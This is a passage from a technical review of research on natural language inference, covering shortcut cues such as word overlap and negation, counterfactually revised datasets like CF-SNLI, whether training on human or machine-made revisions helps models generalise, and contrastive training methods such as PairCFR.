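| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large appears to depend heavily on overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly at all when tested on the MNLI pairs. HANS requires understanding passive verbs and words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so some of the model's errors there probably reflect unfamiliar grammar. The MNLI pairs may be too easy, since many of their hypotheses probably contain "not", which would lead a model to the right answer through another shortcut.

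Unfamiliar wording should be less of a problem for CF-SNLI, because BERT could barely tell its revised sentences from the originals. There are exceptions, such as the premise that mentions a cycling competition "for people above 7 ft". Probably no photo caption in SNLI's training data resembles it.

### Replacing the words that people marked

Experiments that control which words a model can learn from give more direct evidence about causes. In e-SNLI, people marked the words in each pair that explain its label. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues replaced either the marked words or all the others with random words, in the training data only, and then trained BERT.

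Their linear model makes a prediction for each condition. Noise on the marked words should push BERT towards spurious features and hurt it most on unfamiliar data. Noise on the other words should push it towards the causes, so that accuracy on unfamiliar data holds up comparatively well. The scores are percentages:

| Test data | No words replaced | All marked words replaced | All other words replaced |
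|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI pairs like those in training | 91.6 | 71.9 | 85.4 |
| RP | 72.7 | 51.4 | 70.4 |
| RH | 84.7 | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as its training set | 75.6 | 53.3 | 70.8 |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 77.9 | 52.5 | 72.8 |

The experiment used only the entailment and contradiction labels, so random guessing would score 50%. This is why BERT's 72.7% on RP looks so much better than its scores with three labels.

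Without useful information from the marked words, BERT still reached 71.9% on SNLI but was close to chance on the other four test sets. The unmarked words in SNLI must therefore contain cues that work almost only within SNLI, and a model that has to rely on them fails on RP. This is good evidence that shortcuts lead to low scores, which is half of the usual argument. It doesn't show that a normally trained BERT makes errors for the same reason, since that model could learn from the marked words.

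The other prediction was less well supported. Replacing the unmarked words lowered accuracy on unfamiliar data by 2.3 to 5.5 points, slightly less than the 6.2-point drop on SNLI. By contrast, replacing the unmarked words in film reviews raised one simple classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews by 1.5 points.

The two kinds of replacement are also hard to compare. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, which ruled out every neutral pair. In many of the remaining pairs, the marked words outnumber the others, so replacing all the marked words destroys more of the text than replacing all the others. Comparing test sets within a column avoids this problem, because the same trained model produced all the scores in that column.

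### Removing a suspected cue but keeping the label

CF-SNLI's editors change the label and leave most cues in place, whereas the edits in *UNMASK* remove one suspected cue and keep the label. If a model doesn't use that cue, its predictions should hardly change after an *UNMASK* edit.

Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o propose 625 surface patterns for MNLI, each written as a short piece of code that checks whether a sentence pair contains it. They removed faulty and duplicate patterns, which left 172, and then used statistical tests and a ranking to narrow these to ten. GPT-4o then edited each pattern out of a sample of pairs, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the label still held. They counted a pattern as a real shortcut if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

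Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, depending on the definition of overlap. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points. These figures are upper limits on the effect of each pattern, because rewording a sentence to reduce word overlap also changes other things about it.

The labels are also a weak point here. A person checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that 45 clearly kept their label. The other five were borderline cases in which the edit softened or narrowed the claim, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". Such cases are hard to avoid with negation, because "not" is often what makes a pair a contradiction.

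Five doubtful edits in 50 could matter. If one edit in ten really changed the label, a perfect model's probability for the original label would fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero on those pairs. Its average across all pairs would fall by about ten points, more than the measured effect of negation.

Comparing the models partly addresses the concern that the edits changed the correct labels. Three patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT by 7 to 10 points and RoBERTa by less than 3, though both models were tested on the same edited pairs. If the edits had changed the labels, RoBERTa, the more accurate model, should have been affected at least as much. BERT therefore more likely relied on a shortcut for these three patterns. This reasoning doesn't apply to overlap or simple negation, which affected both models.

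One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, failed the test on both models. It had the strongest link to a label of the ten patterns, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. Their conclusion is plausible, but this case barely supports it. The average fall was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation, but the test had only 27 edited pairs. They calculate that a test of that size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting such an effect.

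Before making any edits, Ravuru and Srivastava screened the ten patterns in a way that resembles the usual reading of a low RP score. They took pairs that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one it suggests, and checked whether the model wrongly chose the suggested label more often than on pairs without the pattern. All ten patterns passed this screening for both models, but the edits then confirmed only six of them for RoBERTa.

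## Does training on human-revised pairs help on other data?

Training on revised pairs clearly helps a model with other revised pairs. Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on several mixtures of original pairs, revised premises (RP) and revised hypotheses (RH). The scores are percentages:

| Training data | Pairs | Originals | RP | RH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 8,300 | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
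| Originals, RP and RH | 8,300 | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| RP and RH | 6,600 | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| RP only | 3,300 | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| RH only | 3,300 | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |

With the training set fixed at 8,300 pairs, using revisions for most of them raised accuracy by 20 points on RP and 3.5 points on RH, but lowered it by 4.3 points on the originals. On RP, BERT scored higher with this small set than with 500,000 ordinary SNLI pairs, which gave 54.3%.

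Training on one kind of revision helped little with the other. BERT scored 50.1% on RH after training on RP, and 47.4% on RP after training on RH. It did worse on both the originals and RH after training on RP alone than after training on just 1,670 original pairs, which gave 72.2% on the originals and 59.5% on RH. This is probably because training on RP teaches a model to avoid the label that a hypothesis suggests, which helps on RP but hurts on ordinary pairs.

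The 20-point gain on RP therefore depends on having seen RP pairs in training, and the same pool of workers wrote the training and test revisions under the same instructions. Testing whether the model has learned something more general requires data from another source. Kaushik and colleagues did this for film reviews but not for NLI. BERT trained on a mix of 3,400 original and revised reviews outperformed BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on Twitter posts and 4.1 on Yelp reviews.

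### Does the gain carry over to MNLI?

Huang and colleagues ran the missing test for NLI in 2020. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the 8,300 pairs of CF-SNLI (originals included), on the 1,700 originals alone, and on five different samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They trained 20 models in each round, with randomly chosen training settings, and compared the median scores on MNLI's 20,000 validation pairs.

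Training on CF-SNLI gave better results on other data than training on its original pairs alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Someone with 1,700 labelled pairs would therefore gain from adding revised pairs, but could expect to gain as much from adding new ordinary ones.

One possible reason is that revised pairs contain less variety. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct word sequences in each training set:

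| Length of sequence | 8,300 ordinary pairs | CF-SNLI, 8,300 pairs | 1,700 originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Two words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| Three words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| Four words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

CF-SNLI has about 70% as many distinct sequences of two to four words as ordinary data. The design makes a shortfall unavoidable because the five pairs in a family contain only six different sentences (three premises and three hypotheses), while five unrelated pairs contain ten. The edited sentences also repeat most of the words in the originals.

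Huang and colleagues also used two collections of diagnostic pairs. One, from the GLUE benchmark, covers word meaning, sentence structure, logic and world knowledge. The other is a group of stress tests that Naik and others generated from MNLI in 2018, for instance by adding spelling errors. The three training sets mostly ranked as they had on MNLI. The exception was the negation stress test, which appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. On that test, models trained on CF-SNLI, which adds 6,600 revisions to 1,700 originals, did worse than models trained on the originals alone.

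### What if edits are cheaper than new examples?

Comparing equal numbers of pairs is fair if an edit costs as much as a new pair. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied how the comparison changes when edits are cheaper. Crowd workers edited yes/no questions from BoolQ, adding or removing up to four words to flip the answer, and tried to find edits that left a RoBERTa model unsure. This produced a set of 17,000 questions based on 4,000 originals.

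Let *r* be the cost of an edited question divided by the cost of a new one. If a dataset has *C* groups, each with one original and *c* − 1 edits, its cost in units of one new question is

b = C · (1 + (c − 1) · r)

With groups of four, a budget of 1,500 buys 1,500 questions when *r* is 1 and 3,000 when *r* is one third.

At a ratio of 0.6, RoBERTa-large models trained on edited groups were 9% more robust to small changes on 339 questions that experts had edited. They also did 4.5% better on 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset. At a ratio of 1, group size made no difference on two of the three test sets, which matches the result for NLI.

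The practical value of edits therefore depends on their price. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question, one third of the $0.60 they guessed was typical for a new one. CF-SNLI's editors received $0.65 per revision, more than that guess, and a new SNLI hypothesis is probably quicker to write than a new BoolQ question. Joshi and He cite another crowdsourcing study from 2020 in which edited and new examples cost about the same. So for NLI, the price ratio of edited to new examples seems close to 1, and at that ratio edits have no advantage.

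Price matters less when no more original examples are available, for example in a language with few speakers. Khashabi and colleagues think edits are useful in this situation, since they work about as well as the same number of new examples.

### Why partial edits can mislead a model

Editing an example to change its label shows a model one reason for the label but can hide the others. In an example from Joshi and He, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and it entails the hypothesis that the two children near her are eating something. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to produce a contradiction. All the other words now occur with both labels, so a classifier that weighs each word separately would ignore them and miss a contradiction made by changing "two" to "three".

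They express the idea in a small linear model. The label *y* is 1 or −1, and each example has two groups of features:

x_r = μ_r · y + noise

x_s = μ_s · y + noise

The robust features *x_r* have the same relation to the label in all data, but the spurious features *x_s* have this relation only in the training data. A least-squares regression gives weight to both groups because they are related to the label in the same way in the training data.

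Suppose that editors flip the label of every example, shift all the robust features by −2μ_r · y to where they would typically be for the new label, and leave the spurious features unchanged. Every combination of spurious features then occurs once with each label, so these features no longer predict the label. A regression on the originals and revisions together gives them a weight of zero and uses only the robust features, without anyone having to identify which features are spurious.

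This works only if the editors change every robust feature. If they leave one alone, it keeps its value while the label flips, as a spurious feature does, so the regression gives it no weight either.

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 states when partial edits are worse than none. They set the noise variances to 1 and give the robust and spurious features equal strength (‖μ_r‖² = ‖μ_s‖² = 1). They measure error as the average squared difference from the predictions of the ideal robust classifier, on test data in which the spurious features carry no information. Training on originals alone gives an error of 1/6. If the edited features hold a share *t* of the robust features' strength, they calculate the error after partial edits as

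1/2 + t/(1 + t) − t

This exceeds 1/6 when *t* is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767. By this calculation, edits that cover less than about 77% of the robust signal do more harm than good.

The proof contains a slip, however. It treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the test data. They are independent for a given label, but since both follow the label, they are correlated overall. With that correlation included, the error is

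(1 − t)/(2 · (1 + t))

and the threshold falls to exactly 1/2.

| Share of the robust signal edited (*t*) | Error as published | Error with the missing term | Error with no edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Partial edits can still do harm, but they have to miss more than half of the signal.

A second analysis supports the lower figure. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls the problem myopia and compares the angles between classifiers instead of their errors. With the same settings, its formulas also give a threshold of 1/2. If the spurious features have strength *s* instead of 1, both methods give a threshold of 1/(1 + *s*), so the edits have to be more complete when the spurious features in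 the original data are weaker. When those features are a quarter as strong as the robust ones, edits must cover 80% of the robust signal before they help.

Fan and colleagues use this to explain why revised film reviews help more than revised NLI pairs. A review's label depends on relatively few things, mostly words of praise or criticism, and an editor who reverses the label must change most of them. An NLI label can depend on any detail of the two sentences, and an editor usually needs to change only one. They acknowledge that the model is idealized because it treats the parts of a sentence as independent.

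### What happens when a model sees only one type of edit?

To test the idea on real data, Joshi and He used linguistic rules to sort CF-SNLI's edits into six types:

| Type | What the editor did | Example | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Added or removed a negation | "A dog is not fetching anything" | 200 |
| Quantifier | Changed a number word | "many" becomes "three" | 344 |
| Lexical | Swapped a few words for others of the same part of speech | "swimming" becomes "running" | 1,568 |
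| Insert | Only added words | "man" becomes "tall man" | 1,462 |
| Delete | Only removed words | "lazy person" becomes "person" | 562 |
| Resemantic | Replaced a short phrase and left the rest of the sentence structure alone | "saw" becomes "had just met" | 2,760 |

The counts include the original version of each edited pair, so there are only about 100 negation edits. Phrase replacements, which Joshi and He call resemantic edits, make up 40% of the total.

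They then trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, with 700 originals and their 700 edits, and tested it on every type. The baseline was 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The scores are average percentages over five random seeds:

| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
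| Insert | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word swaps or insertions improved results on edits of the same type by about 4 points, but usually worsened them on other types. The largest drop was 14 points, for a model trained on insertions and tested on negation, though that test has only 80 examples and a standard error of about 5 points. Training on insertions did help with deletions, which are the same change in reverse. Training on phrase replacements transferred best to other types, probably because this broad category includes changes much like those in the others.

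The evidence of harm is weaker than this table suggests. In an appendix, Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data. Training on word swaps or phrase replacements beat ordinary data on all six types, by 0.5 to 7 points. Only training on insertions still hurt performance, by 4 points on word swaps, 2 on phrase replacements, 1 on quantifiers and 9 on negation. Each type still helped most with its own kind, but the claim that learning one type damages performance on others rests mainly on insertions.

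The harm also largely disappeared when edits were a small part of the training data. Joshi and He trained on 7,000 examples, 10% of them edits of a single type. Accuracy across all edit types rose from 71.4% with ordinary data alone to between 72.9% and 73.4%, and a model trained with insertion edits matched the baseline on negation edits. The ordinary pairs apparently kept the model from relying mainly on what the editors had changed.

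### More types, more data and better pretraining

If the lack of variety is the problem, adding more types of edit should help. Joshi and He trained models on 1,400 examples, starting with only insertions and adding one type at a time while keeping the total fixed. Accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types, and with all six it was higher than with 1,400 ordinary pairs.

Adding more revised data of the same mixture was less useful. With fewer than about 2,000 training examples, models trained on CF-SNLI did better on MNLI than models trained on the same amount of SNLI. Beyond that, more CF-SNLI data helped little, and the models trained on SNLI did better. New SNLI pairs add new topics and new reasons for a label, while editors tend to repeat the same kinds of change. SNLI's advantage at larger sizes is consistent with the result of Huang and colleagues, who tested only the full 8,300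 pairs.

Better pretraining also reduces the benefit. The table shows accuracy on MNLI after training on SNLI or on the same amount of data from CF-SNLI and its original pairs. The figures for Qiu and colleagues are averages of the two halves of MNLI.

| Study | Model | Ordinary SNLI | CF-SNLI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and He | BERT | 59.7 | 60.2 | +0.5 |
| Qiu and colleagues | BERT | 58.4 | 59.7 | +1.3 |
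| Joshi and He | RoBERTa | 73.8 | 70.0 | −3.8 |
| Qiu and colleagues | RoBERTa | 70.8 | 70.6 | −0.2 |

Training on revised pairs helped BERT slightly but did not help RoBERTa. Joshi and He suggest that a better-pretrained model needs the revisions less because it can already learn less common reasons for a label from the few ordinary pairs that show them.

Unlike the studies with negative results, Fan and colleagues found that revised data generally beat the same amount of original data, for both RoBERTa and BERT. The studies report similar scores for RoBERTa after training on CF-SNLI (70.0%, 70.6% and, from Fan and colleagues, 71.0%), but different scores after training on ordinary data. These baseline scores depend on which SNLI pairs the researchers draw and how they tune the training, and a difference of 3 points between two baselines is enough to make revised data look as good as original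 data instead of worse. Huang and colleagues' design protects best against such accidental differences because it uses five samples of SNLI and many runs.

### Stronger cues from negation and word overlap

Negation is where revised data does the most consistent harm. Models trained on CF-SNLI pick up its strengthened link between negation and contradiction. Joshi and He measured the effect on two sets of pairs:

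| Training data | Negation stress test | MNLI pairs with a negated hypothesis and no contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 57.5 | 63.3 |
| CF-SNLI | 49.6 | 55.7 |

Both losses are close to 8 points, much larger than the variation between runs. The second set matters more in practice because people wrote its sentences, whereas no one would naturally add "and false is not true" to a hypothesis.

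Qiu and colleagues found the same effect on the stress test. When they replaced ordinary training pairs with revised ones, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 35.4% for BERT and from 52.5% to 45.8% for RoBERTa. Three research groups have now observed this effect.

The evidence on word overlap is less complete. The editors strengthened this cue too, so a model could learn to rely on it more. HANS should detect this, but Joshi and He's models scored below 10% on the HANS pairs without entailment whether they were trained on SNLI or CF-SNLI, and Huang and colleagues' models scored below 3%. These scores are too close to zero to show whether one training set is worse than the other.

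In Qiu and colleagues' runs, training on CF-SNLI had an advantage of 4 points for BERT and 3 for RoBERTa on the word-overlap stress test from Naik's collection. That test lowers the overlap by adding an irrelevant phrase to the hypothesis, so it detects models that treat low overlap as a sign that the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. A model can avoid this mistake and still rely too much on high overlap as a sign of entailment.

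### How often should an edit change the label?

CF-SNLI's editors changed the label every time, but Gardner and colleagues recommend changing it about half the time to remove cues. They define the edit sensitivity *s* of a word as the probability that an edit changes the label, given that the word occurs in the edited text. For a task with two labels, they prove that a set of edited examples is free of single-word cues in only three cases: the original data had none, every edit adds or removes the word, or *s* is 1/2. The first case needs no repair and the second is hardly possible in real sentences, so the practical target is an *s* of 1/2.

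The same reasoning extends to three labels. Suppose that a share *p* of a word's examples have its favoured label. Editors leave the word alone, change the label with probability *s*, and choose equally often between the other two. The word's share of the favoured label after editing is

p · (1 − s) + (1 − p) · s/2

This equals one third for every *p* only when *s* is 2/3.

When every edit changes the label, *s* is 1 and the share becomes (1 − *p*)/2, so the cue is reversed instead of removed. In SNLI, 86% of examples with "is sleeping" are labeled contradiction, so in RP about 7% would be.

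Keeping the originals solves this problem for RP, because two of the three pairs with the same hypothesis then have a changed label, which is the required 2/3. Kaushik and colleagues saw this effect when they added 1,670 originals to RP and RH. BERT's accuracy on the originals rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, and its accuracy on RP did not fall.

It doesn't solve the problem for RH, because the calculation assumes that the words an editor changes are unrelated to the new label, and editors who need a contradiction often use "no". Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that human edits never fully meet their independence assumptions, and recommend monitoring the data for cues as it is collected.

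In the expert-edited BoolQ questions, the median sensitivity was 0.43, and almost no words still predicted the answer. In the expert-edited film reviews, the sensitivity was 1, and words predicted the label as often as before the edits. Two datasets are too few to establish the rule, since questions and reviews differ in other ways, but the result is what the proof predicts.

Another reason to include edits that keep the label is that CF-SNLI never shows a model a small change that makes no difference, such as "man" becoming "guy". Label-preserving edits correct a model that reacts too much to changes, whereas label-changing edits, as Joshi and He point out, correct one that reacts too little.

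### Can better training restore the benefit?

Ordinary training shuffles the pairs and treats each one separately, so the model never learns which revision belongs to which original. Several researchers have tried to use this information without collecting new data.

Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, used the direction of each edit. A network turns a sentence pair into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point. The gradient at that point is the direction in which the network's output changes fastest. Their method adds a penalty when this direction differs from the direction that leads from the original to its revision:

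penalty = 1 − cos(gradient, revision − original)

With small models, adding the revised pairs in the ordinary way lowered accuracy on MNLI from 46.0% to 42.4%, and the penalty raised it to 46.8%. Most of that recovery didn't depend on the edits, since the model still reached 45.7% when the researchers matched pairs at random instead of by family.

Fan and colleagues added two other penalties. One treats the originals and the revisions as two environments and favours features that predict the label equally well in both. The other keeps an original and its revision close in every respect that does not affect the prediction. Together, the penalties raised accuracy on MNLI from 63.5% to 64.7% for BERT and from 71.0% to 72.7% for RoBERTa.

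Qiu and colleagues' method, PairCFR, uses contrastive learning, which pulls the network's representations of examples with the same label together and pushes those of examples with different labels apart. They argue that ordinary training encourages the model to rely mostly on the edited words, because that is the easiest way to separate an original from its revision. In contrastive learning, the model must also separate each example from unrelated ones with other labels, which differ from it in many ways, so the edited words are not enough to tell them apart.

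For an example *i*, another example *p* with the same label, and all examples *n* in the batch with other labels, the contrastive loss is the average over *p* of

−log [ exp(s_ip/τ) / ( exp(s_ip/τ) + Σ_n exp(s_in/τ) ) ]

Here *s* is the cosine similarity of two representations and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar ones. A weight λ balances this loss against the usual one:

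total loss = λ · contrastive loss + (1 − λ) · ordinary loss

PairCFR also puts each original in the same batch as its revisions.

Qiu and colleagues reran the earlier methods under the same conditions, with seven runs each and equal amounts of training data. Each score is again the average over the two halves of MNLI. Sentence-BERT is a version of BERT designed for comparing sentences.

| Training pairs | Method | BERT | RoBERTa | Sentence-BERT |
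|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Ordinary | 58.4 | 70.8 | 54.9 |
| SNLI | Contrastive, with paraphrases | 58.2 | 71.5 | 55.3 |
| CF-SNLI | Ordinary | 59.7 | 70.6 | 57.3 |
| CF-SNLI | Gradient penalty | 61.2 | 71.4 | 57.2 |
| CF-SNLI | Fan and colleagues' penalties | 60.1 | 70.8 | 50.7 |
| CF-SNLI | PairCFR | 61.4 | 72.0 | 59.0 |

PairCFR did best with all three models. Compared with ordinary training on SNLI, it gained 3.0 points for BERT, 1.2 for RoBERTa and 4.1 for Sentence-BERT. The gradient penalty did nearly as well with BERT and RoBERTa. Fan and colleagues' penalties gave smaller gains than in their own experiments.

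Contrastive training also works on ordinary SNLI pairs, with machine-made paraphrases as the examples to pull together. For RoBERTa, this method came within half a point of PairCFR, so the revised pairs added very little. They added more than 3 points for BERT and Sentence-BERT, so RoBERTa, the stronger model, again gained less from the edits.

Both parts of PairCFR seem to help. Averaged over MNLI and three stress tests, BERT scored 52.7% with ordinary training on shuffled revised pairs. The score rose to 53.5% with only families placed in the same batch, 54.2% with contrastive learning alone, and 55.6% with both.

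PairCFR also recovered some of the accuracy lost on negation. RoBERTa scored 55.2% on the stress test, against 52.5% with ordinary SNLI training. BERT and Sentence-BERT improved too but remained below their scores with ordinary data. All three models still scored about 3 to 5 points lower on SNLI's own test pairs than after training on SNLI, because they were trained on an unusual mixture.

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained T5-base, a smaller version of T5-11B, on between one and four revisions per original. The average score on the same five tests rose from 58.6% to 64.5%. They attribute this to more diverse edits, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 pairs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of more data.

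The full set also beat 20,000 ordinary pairs, which averaged 61.2%. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the word-overlap stress test, where T5 gained 14.2 points. It gained 1.5 and 0.2 points on the two halves of MNLI and less than half a point on each of the other tests. Still, 8,300 revised pairs matched 20,000 ordinary ones on MNLI, which is a good result. If it holds for other models, revised pairs would be worth their price even at a cost ratio of 1.

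Neutral pairs seem to be the hardest to use. BERT's average rose from 53.9% to 55.6% when Qiu and colleagues left them out of the contrastive loss. In all entailment pairs, the premise supports the hypothesis, but pairs can be neutral for many unrelated reasons, so they share little that contrastive learning can use. *SALAD* (2025), a later contrastive method, also leaves out neutral pairs and edits only between entailment and contradiction.

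Most recent work, including *SALAD*, uses edits written by a language model. *Macro* (2026) and *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* also train on such edits, and both test their models on the dataset the originals came from. These tests can show a gain in ordinary accuracy but not whether it carries over to other data. PairCFR therefore appears to be the most recent method with a reported out-of-domain gain from CF-SNLI's human edits.

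## Can machine-made revisions replace human ones?

Training on machine-made revisions seems to help models on other datasets about as much as training on human ones does. Machine-made revisions are harder to trust as test data, because nothing guarantees that their new labels are right and people have checked few of them. A human revision in CF-SNLI cost roughly 83 cents, while a program can write thousands for far less each.

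Yang and colleagues use CF-SNLI as their main test. They start from its roughly 1,670 original training pairs, leave out the human revisions, and have programs write an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory pair for each original. People wrote the test revisions in RP and RH, so the model cannot score well on them by learning patterns peculiar to the programs' edits.

### Swapping one noun

The first of their two methods changes a single word. It takes one sentence from a pair and copies it, so that premise and hypothesis are identical and the pair is an entailment. It then picks a random noun in one of the copies and replaces it with a related word from WordNet, a dictionary that records how word meanings relate. The relation determines the label:

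| Label wanted | Replacement in the premise | Replacement in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Synonym or more specific word | Synonym or more general word |
| Neutral | More general word | More specific word |
| Contradiction | Opposite, or another word of the same kind | Opposite, or another word of the same kind |

If the hypothesis describes a panting dog, the premise can describe a panting puppy (entailment), a panting animal (neutral) or a panting wolf (contradiction). Copying the hypothesis first ensures that nothing else affects the label. Without the copy, changing a word may not change the label. If the premise only mentions a person walking, for example, the hypothesis is neutral whether it describes a man or a woman walking.

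WordNet's relations do not always determine the label, though. In one published example, the premise has a man in a pointed hat carrying bags of food, the hypothesis has a boy doing so, and the label is neutral. Most readers would call this a contradiction. The program probably mislabeled it because, in WordNet, "boy" can also be an informal word for a grown man. Another example labels a musician rehearsing for a concert and a cowboy doing the same as a contradiction, but a cowboy can be a musician. Words of the same kind often don't exclude each other when they name occupations, as they do when they name species.

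In the method's new pairs, the premise and hypothesis differ by at most a word or so whatever the label, so high word overlap no longer suggests entailment. This is one advantage over the human editing in CF-SNLI, which strengthened the link between overlap and entailment.

### Writing a whole sentence

The second method uses T5, a language model that turns one text into another. Yang and colleagues train it on the original pairs to write a hypothesis for a given premise and label, or a premise for a given hypothesis and label. They keep a new pair only if a classifier trained on the same original pairs gives it the intended label with at least 90% confidence. They then add the new pairs to the training data, retrain both models, and repeat the process until more than 95% of the original pairs have a new pair for each label.

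For a premise about a man riding a bicycle while holding planks of wood, T5 wrote that he is riding a bike (entailment), biking to work (neutral) and sitting on a couch (contradiction). These sentences are not small edits, and they follow the habits of SNLI's writers, who drop details from the caption for entailment, invent a purpose for neutral and choose an incompatible activity for contradiction. The word "couch" is itself a cue, since 81% of the SNLI hypotheses that contain it are contradictions, according to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*.

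The filter is unlikely to remove such sentences, because a classifier that has learned to associate couches with contradiction will be especially confident about this one. The classifier also learned from fewer than 1,700 pairs, and a BERT model trained on them labels only 76% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. Yang and colleagues do not report checking the generated labels by hand.

### Comparing an original with its three new pairs

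Training then begins with contrastive learning, which here measures how similar the network's representation of the original is to those of its three new pairs. If *s* is the similarity and *y* the original's label, the loss is

−log [ exp(s_y/T) / ( exp(s_entailment/T) + exp(s_neutral/T) + exp(s_contradiction/T) ) ]

The loss is small when the original is much closer to the new pair with its own label than to the other two. Because *T* is 0.1, small differences in similarity have a large effect on the loss. When all three similarities are equal, the fraction is one third and the loss is 1.10. When the matching pair has a similarity of 0.9 and the others 0.6, the fraction is 0.91 and the loss falls to 0.09. This loss compares the original only with its own revisions, whereas PairCFR, the contrastive method for human revisions, also compares an example with unrelated ones. After this step,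 the model is trained on the labels in the ordinary way.

The scores below are percentages. The MNLI column covers the half with the same kinds of text as MNLI's training data.

| Model | Training | Originals | RP | RH | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Originals only | 75.5 | 41.8 | 64.5 | 52.1 |
| BERT | Originals, ordinary contrastive learning | 75.7 | 42.3 | 65.9 | 52.8 |
| BERT | With machine-made pairs | 77.7 | 46.5 | 67.3 | 59.5 |
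| BERT | With machine-made pairs and the new loss | 79.3 | 47.5 | 68.0 | 60.1 |
| RoBERTa | Originals only | 81.4 | 51.5 | 68.2 | 58.5 |
| RoBERTa | Originals, ordinary contrastive learning | 82.0 | 51.5 | 68.6 | 59.9 |
| RoBERTa | With machine-made pairs | 84.5 | 59.3 | 73.3 | 69.7 |
| RoBERTa | With machine-made pairs and the new loss | 84.7 | 59.6 | 73.6 | 70.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the added pairs, which account for 4.7 points of BERT's 5.7-point gain on RP and 7.8 of RoBERTa's 8.1. The contrastive loss contributes the rest.

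The gains on MNLI are large, but the models started from very little data, and Yang and colleagues did not test how much the same number of ordinary pairs would have helped. Still, BERT's 60.1% and RoBERTa's 70.5% are close to what Joshi and He, and Qiu and colleagues, measured after training on CF-SNLI with its human revisions. The machine-made pairs therefore cost almost nothing and bring both models to about the level that several thousand additional human-written pairs would.

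Human revisions still work far better than machine-made ones on RP. BERT reached 64.6% there after training on CF-SNLI's human edits, 17 points more than with the machine-made pairs. The gap is partly because the same pool of workers wrote both the training and test edits.

### SSMBA, MASKER and C2L

Yang and colleagues compare their method with three earlier ones that also need no human editors. SSMBA masks random words, has a language model fill the gaps, and uses a classifier's predicted probabilities as the new labels. MASKER hides the words that a classifier relies on most and trains the model to use the surrounding context. C2L makes two copies of a sentence, masking a word that seems to decide the label in the first and some other word in the second. It then trains the model to treat only the second copy as equivalent to the original.

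*C2L* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues) finds the deciding word most carefully of the three. It first ranks words by how strongly they affect the classifier's loss. BERT then proposes four replacements for a high-ranking word. *C2L* accepts the word only if the classifier's predictions for the four new sentences are spread across the labels, so a single wrong prediction matters less.

The published comparison has two flaws. The scores for the earlier methods come from Choi and colleagues, whose plain BERT model scored 77.4% on the originals and 40.9% on RP, so the starting points differ. And the row that cites MASKER actually belongs to a masking method that Choi and colleagues built as a comparison for their own. They tested MASKER itself only on transfer between other datasets. Measured against each study's own BERT model, the changes in percentage points are:

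| Method | Originals | RP | RH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSMBA | −1.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Masking method cited as MASKER | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| C2L | −1.2 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | +3.8 | +5.7 | +3.5 |

The ranking on RP stays the same. C2L's gain there is uncertain because the scores are averages of three runs, and the plain BERT model's RP score had a standard deviation of 3.8 points. A likely reason for the difference is that SSMBA and C2L never write a sentence to fit a chosen new label. A masked sentence shows a model that a word matters, but not how a different word would affect the label.

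### Machine edits next to human edits

Two studies tested human and machine revisions in the same experiment. In *CREST*, one model marks the words that matter most to the label and a small T5 model replaces them to suit a new label. For NLI, *CREST* only turns entailments into contradictions and vice versa. A RoBERTa classifier predicted the new label for 75% of the machine edits when up to 30% of the words could be replaced, for 81% when up to half could be, and for 94% of the human edits. Two people who rated 50 SNLI examples also found the human edits more valid and more natural.

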